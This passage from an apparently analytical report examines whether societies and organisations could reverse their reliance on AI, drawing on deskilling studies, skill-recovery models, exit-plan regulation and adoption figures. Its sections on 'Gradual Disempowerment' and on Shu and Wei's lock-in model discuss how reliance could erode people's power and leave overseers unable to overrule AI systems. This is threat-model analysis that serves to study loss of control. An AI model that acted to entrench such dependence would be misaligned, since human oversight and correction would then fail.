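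The cut-off never took place, so it is not evidence of how well developers would have coped. But the case shows that a planned withdrawal can collapse even when customers appear to have good substitutes. A supplier may depend on its customers too, and if it expects to lose money from a withdrawal, it has a reason to accept promises of better behaviour instead.

### What happens to people's skills

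A society can replace one AI model with another without people taking over the model's work. Giving up AI altogether would require people who can do that work, and some early evidence suggests that such skills may fade quickly.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. After the clinics introduced it, the doctors used it in some examinations but not in others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

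| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

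That result is worrying, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics carried out 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, about 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even when they used AI in the second period, they found adenomas less often than they had without it in the first. If AI normally helps doctors find adenomas, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed. A randomised study could separate these explanations by giving AI to some doctors and not others, then testing them all without it.

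The study also ended before anyone could find out whether the doctors would recover their skill if the clinics stopped using AI. Recovery matters more for reversibility than the size of the initial fall, because a clinic that needs only three weeks of practice to return to its old detection rate can remove the AI without much trouble.

### A model in which skill does not come back by itself

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes conditions under which stopping AI use would not restore the lost skill. He is concerned with the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people keep up by investigating, experimenting and correcting their own mistakes. If *z* is the level of this skill, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the amount of independent problem-solving people do, his numerical example works as follows:

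change in skill = 4 × *s* × *z*² × (1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*) × *z*

The first part is the skill people gain through practice, and the second is the skill they lose without it. The gain depends on *z*² because people learn faster when they already know a good deal and have skilled colleagues to teach them. People in a profession that has lost most of its experts therefore learn less from each hour of practice.

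Without AI, *s* is 0.85 and skill (*z*) settles at about 0.95. If AI gives people ready-made answers, they do less problem-solving themselves, and once AI use passes about 58% of its maximum, skill falls towards zero. If people then stop using AI altogether, *s* returns to 0.85, but skill recovers only if *z* is still above a threshold just under 0.05. From 0.10 it recovers slowly, while from 0.04 it keeps falling.

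The threshold comes from the assumption that skill is harder to rebuild when little of it remains. If skill were easiest to rebuild from a low level, as when beginners improve quickly, it would return smoothly. Battu did not estimate his figures from data either. In his example, a profession has to lose about 95% of its skill before recovery fails. The fall in the Polish clinics was much smaller, although a detection rate is not the same as skill in Battu's sense.

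Even below the threshold, a government could restore the skill by paying for apprenticeships and retraining until there were enough experts to sustain it. Battu also shows that the result reverses if AI encourages people to explore, for instance by asking for a doctor's own diagnosis before showing its answer. The danger depends on how people use AI as well as how much, and employers can change how their staff use it while their experts are still working.

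### Code that stays after the model has gone

Some of what AI produces remains in use whatever happens to the model. Bun, a program for running JavaScript software, belongs to Anthropic. In 2026 its developers used Claude to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The new code would still run if Anthropic withdrew the model that did the work.

This makes AI-written code like the asbestos in old buildings, because ending new supply does not remove what is already installed. But code is much easier to inspect and replace than pipe insulation. Bun's developers can run its large set of automated tests to check that the program still behaves as it should, and they can return to an older version if they have kept it working.

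Maintenance is a bigger worry. Programmers usually understand code better if they wrote it, so a team that ported a large program with AI may need AI to repair it. Researchers could test this by giving programmers known faults in AI-written and human-written parts of the same program and measuring how long they take to fix each without AI. If the AI-written parts take much longer, withdrawing the models would leave companies with working software that they could no longer safely change.

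### Exit plans and working by hand

Banks are among the few organisations that already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm that relies on an outside technology service for an important function to have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The firm must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. Britain's bank regulator has similar rules, and asks firms to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one after a supplier suddenly fails.

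These rules deal well with dependence on one company. Under the EU act, a bank can plan to move its work to another supplier or bring it in-house. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud could satisfy the rule by preparing to switch to a rival's AI. It would not have to show that its staff could detect fraud without AI, and they might not be able to do so fast enough for modern payments. If a government ordered banks to stop using a whole class of models, many exit plans could fail at once because they relied on the same few alternatives.

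Cyberattacks provide some evidence about how well organisations can work without their computers. In December 2015 attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within hours. In March 2019 criminals locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees. Staff kept many of its plants running by hand, and the BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of pounds.

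None of these companies had lost an AI system, but both attacks show what a fallback requires. The Ukrainian crews had manual switches, and Norsk Hydro could still call on people who remembered the old methods. An electricity company that had replaced its manual switches, or a factory whose experienced workers had died, would have been shut down for much longer. The companies also needed their fallbacks only briefly, whereas a permanent withdrawal of AI would require organisations to work this way for years.

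### Why reliance might weaken the people who could reverse it

Governments phased out leaded petrol and CFCs after they had become entrenched, so entrenchment alone does not make a technology permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes the best argument that AI could be different. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers and customers. People can therefore influence these institutions by striking, withholding money or refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting.

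If AI does most of the work, strikes and similar kinds of pressure become weaker. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to fear them and may listen more to the companies. Any country or firm that holds back risks losing out to rivals that don't, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to slow down. The companies that profit can also use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion.

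Leaded petrol harmed people's health, but governments could still function without it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that reliance on AI gradually removes ordinary people's ability to demand a reversal, so by the time most people want one, they may no longer have enough power to get it. If so, past phase-outs would be a poor guide, because the governments that carried them out still depended on their citizens.

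Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe a similar process inside organisations. Managers send more decisions to whichever system is fastest and cheapest and rearrange work around it, which makes the system even more convenient for the next decision. Human reviewers still sign off the results but can properly examine fewer of them. Eventually, the person in charge on paper may not realistically be able to overrule the system. Shu and Wei assume these pressures in their mathematical model rather than measuring them, so the model explains how lock-in could happen but is not evidence that it is happening.

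*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a coherent argument about a kind of harm that would be difficult to notice in time. Its weakness is that it holds only if AI replaces a very large share of human work, because a government that still relies on its people for taxes, soldiers and votes has to listen to them. The paper also doesn't specify how much reliance on AI would be too much, which makes the argument hard to test while a test could still help.

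### How much organisations rely on AI in 2026

Official figures suggest that most organisations could still manage without AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to US Census Bureau survey results that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. Nearly four fifths of firms were not using it, and "using AI" can mean anything from drafting an occasional email to running a warehouse.

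Large companies have gone further with AI. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. A company that has not yet profited from AI should find it fairly easy to give up.

These averages can hide dependence in a few important places. Most firms might be able to work without AI while the few that process a country's payments could not, and many of the firms without AI rely on those payments. Job statistics may also miss growing dependence. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while workers continue to pick and pack. The workers keep their jobs, so employment figures do not show that the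 warehouse has stopped moving goods by hand.

The share of American firms using AI is also rising. It grew by four percentage points in eight months, and at that pace, six points a year, half of them would be using AI by about 2031. That would leave some time to preserve skills and older equipment, but less than the several decades that earlier technologies took to spread.

Competition weakens dependence on any one company. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and OpenAI handled only a small part of Cursor's traffic. Managers at Meta and Microsoft have asked employees to use Claude less and the companies' own tools more to save money, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*, which relays a report by The Information. None of these organisations planned to use less AI in response to losing a supplier.

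### Why easy switching can deepen dependence

A company that can easily change models risks less by adopting AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install AI now, run a small pilot or wait for better technology. A firm that installs AI now pays a large cost that it cannot recover, and may be stuck with an outdated system. Installing now becomes a better choice if the firm can add more of the later improvements without starting again.

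Suppose that installing AI costs 18 and that today's models would earn a firm 10 a year. Next year's models will be either no better or three times as valuable, with equal chances. Leaving pilots aside, a firm that waits will install AI next year only if the models have improved, which is worth 6 on average. If it installs AI now and can add a share *u* of any improvement, its average result over the two years is:

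install now = 10 − 18 + 10 + 10*u* = 2 + 10*u*

The firm should wait if *u* is below 0.4 and install AI now if it is above. If the system is tied to one model, *u* might be 0.2, and installing now is worth only 4. If the system accepts any supplier's models, *u* might be 0.9, and installing now is worth 11. Tewari is an investor and his model is theoretical, but his reasoning is sound that a firm should start relying on AI models sooner if it can more easily leave any particular one.

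Easy switching between suppliers also affects whether a firm keeps staff who can do the work without AI, which Tewari's model does not cover. Suppose a firm would lose 100 if it had neither AI nor another way to do the work, and that keeping enough trained staff to avoid that loss costs 5 a year. If its only supplier has a 10% chance of failing each year, the expected loss is 10 a year, so the staff are worth keeping. If it can switch freely between three such suppliers that fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.1% and the expected loss falls to 0.1, so the firm lets the staff go.

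The three suppliers may also share a weakness. They could rely on the same chips, or a government could restrict all of them after a disaster. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing all AI for a common reason, the expected loss rises to about 1.1, still much less than the 5 it costs to keep the staff. Each firm therefore sensibly goes without a fallback, but a common failure would leave them all without one on the same day. They could not hire one another's former staff, since every other firm would need them too.

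The Fable 5 suspension caused less disruption than it might have because many other models were available. Such alternatives make governments and developers freer to withdraw a single faulty model. But each such withdrawal also reassures customers that they can rely on AI and don't need to keep a way to work without it.

### How to test whether AI can be removed

An organisation could test how much it depends on AI by switching off every AI system in one part of its operations, from all suppliers at once, and measuring how much essential work the staff could still do. The test should include AI inside other products, such as email filters and scheduling software, which the staff may not know about. The organisation could leave the AI running where staff cannot see it and compare its answers with theirs afterwards, so that a supervisor could step in before a missed tumour or a fraudulent payment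 did any harm.

A one-day shutdown test mostly shows how much work can wait, because staff can postpone tasks and catch up later. A month-long shutdown would show whether they still had the skills and equipment to do the work.

The organisation also needs to know how well it worked before it had AI. Suppose a hospital used to read 800 scans a day, now reads 1,000 with AI, and manages only 700 when the AI is off. The total drop of 300 has two parts:

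- 200 scans are the benefit of AI, which the hospital would give up even if nobody had lost any skill.
- 100 scans are ability that the hospital used to have and has lost since adopting AI.

A hospital that stops using AI to read scans loses the AI's help, and its doctors may also have lost some of their own ability to read them. Only the lost ability shows that the hospital has become harder to return to its earlier state. Losing the AI's help still matters, because patients may have come to depend on the extra scans it made possible, but more staff could replace it. The hospital should count errors as well as scans, since tired doctors might read as many scans but miss more tumours. If few hospitals have records from before they adopted AI, those that have not yet adopted it could start collecting them now.

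Battu proposes an experiment to test whether the loss is lasting. Researchers would randomly assign teams to reach the same level of AI use, some after long, heavy use and others after very little. All the teams would then solve unfamiliar problems without AI. If the heavy users did worse, their past use would be the cause, since every team's current use was the same. Retraining a random half of the teams would show how much of the skill comes back and how long that takes.

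Finally, a government could test whether it can order the removal of an AI system. It could pick one system in one agency, set a date to stop using it, and publish how long the agency took, what replaced the system and whether staff secretly kept using the old one. The Pentagon's seven months is a first figure for how long it takes to change supplier. It would be more informative to know how long an agency takes to replace AI with people. A government could find this out in a small office that processes permits or benefit claims, where a mistake would be easy to correct.
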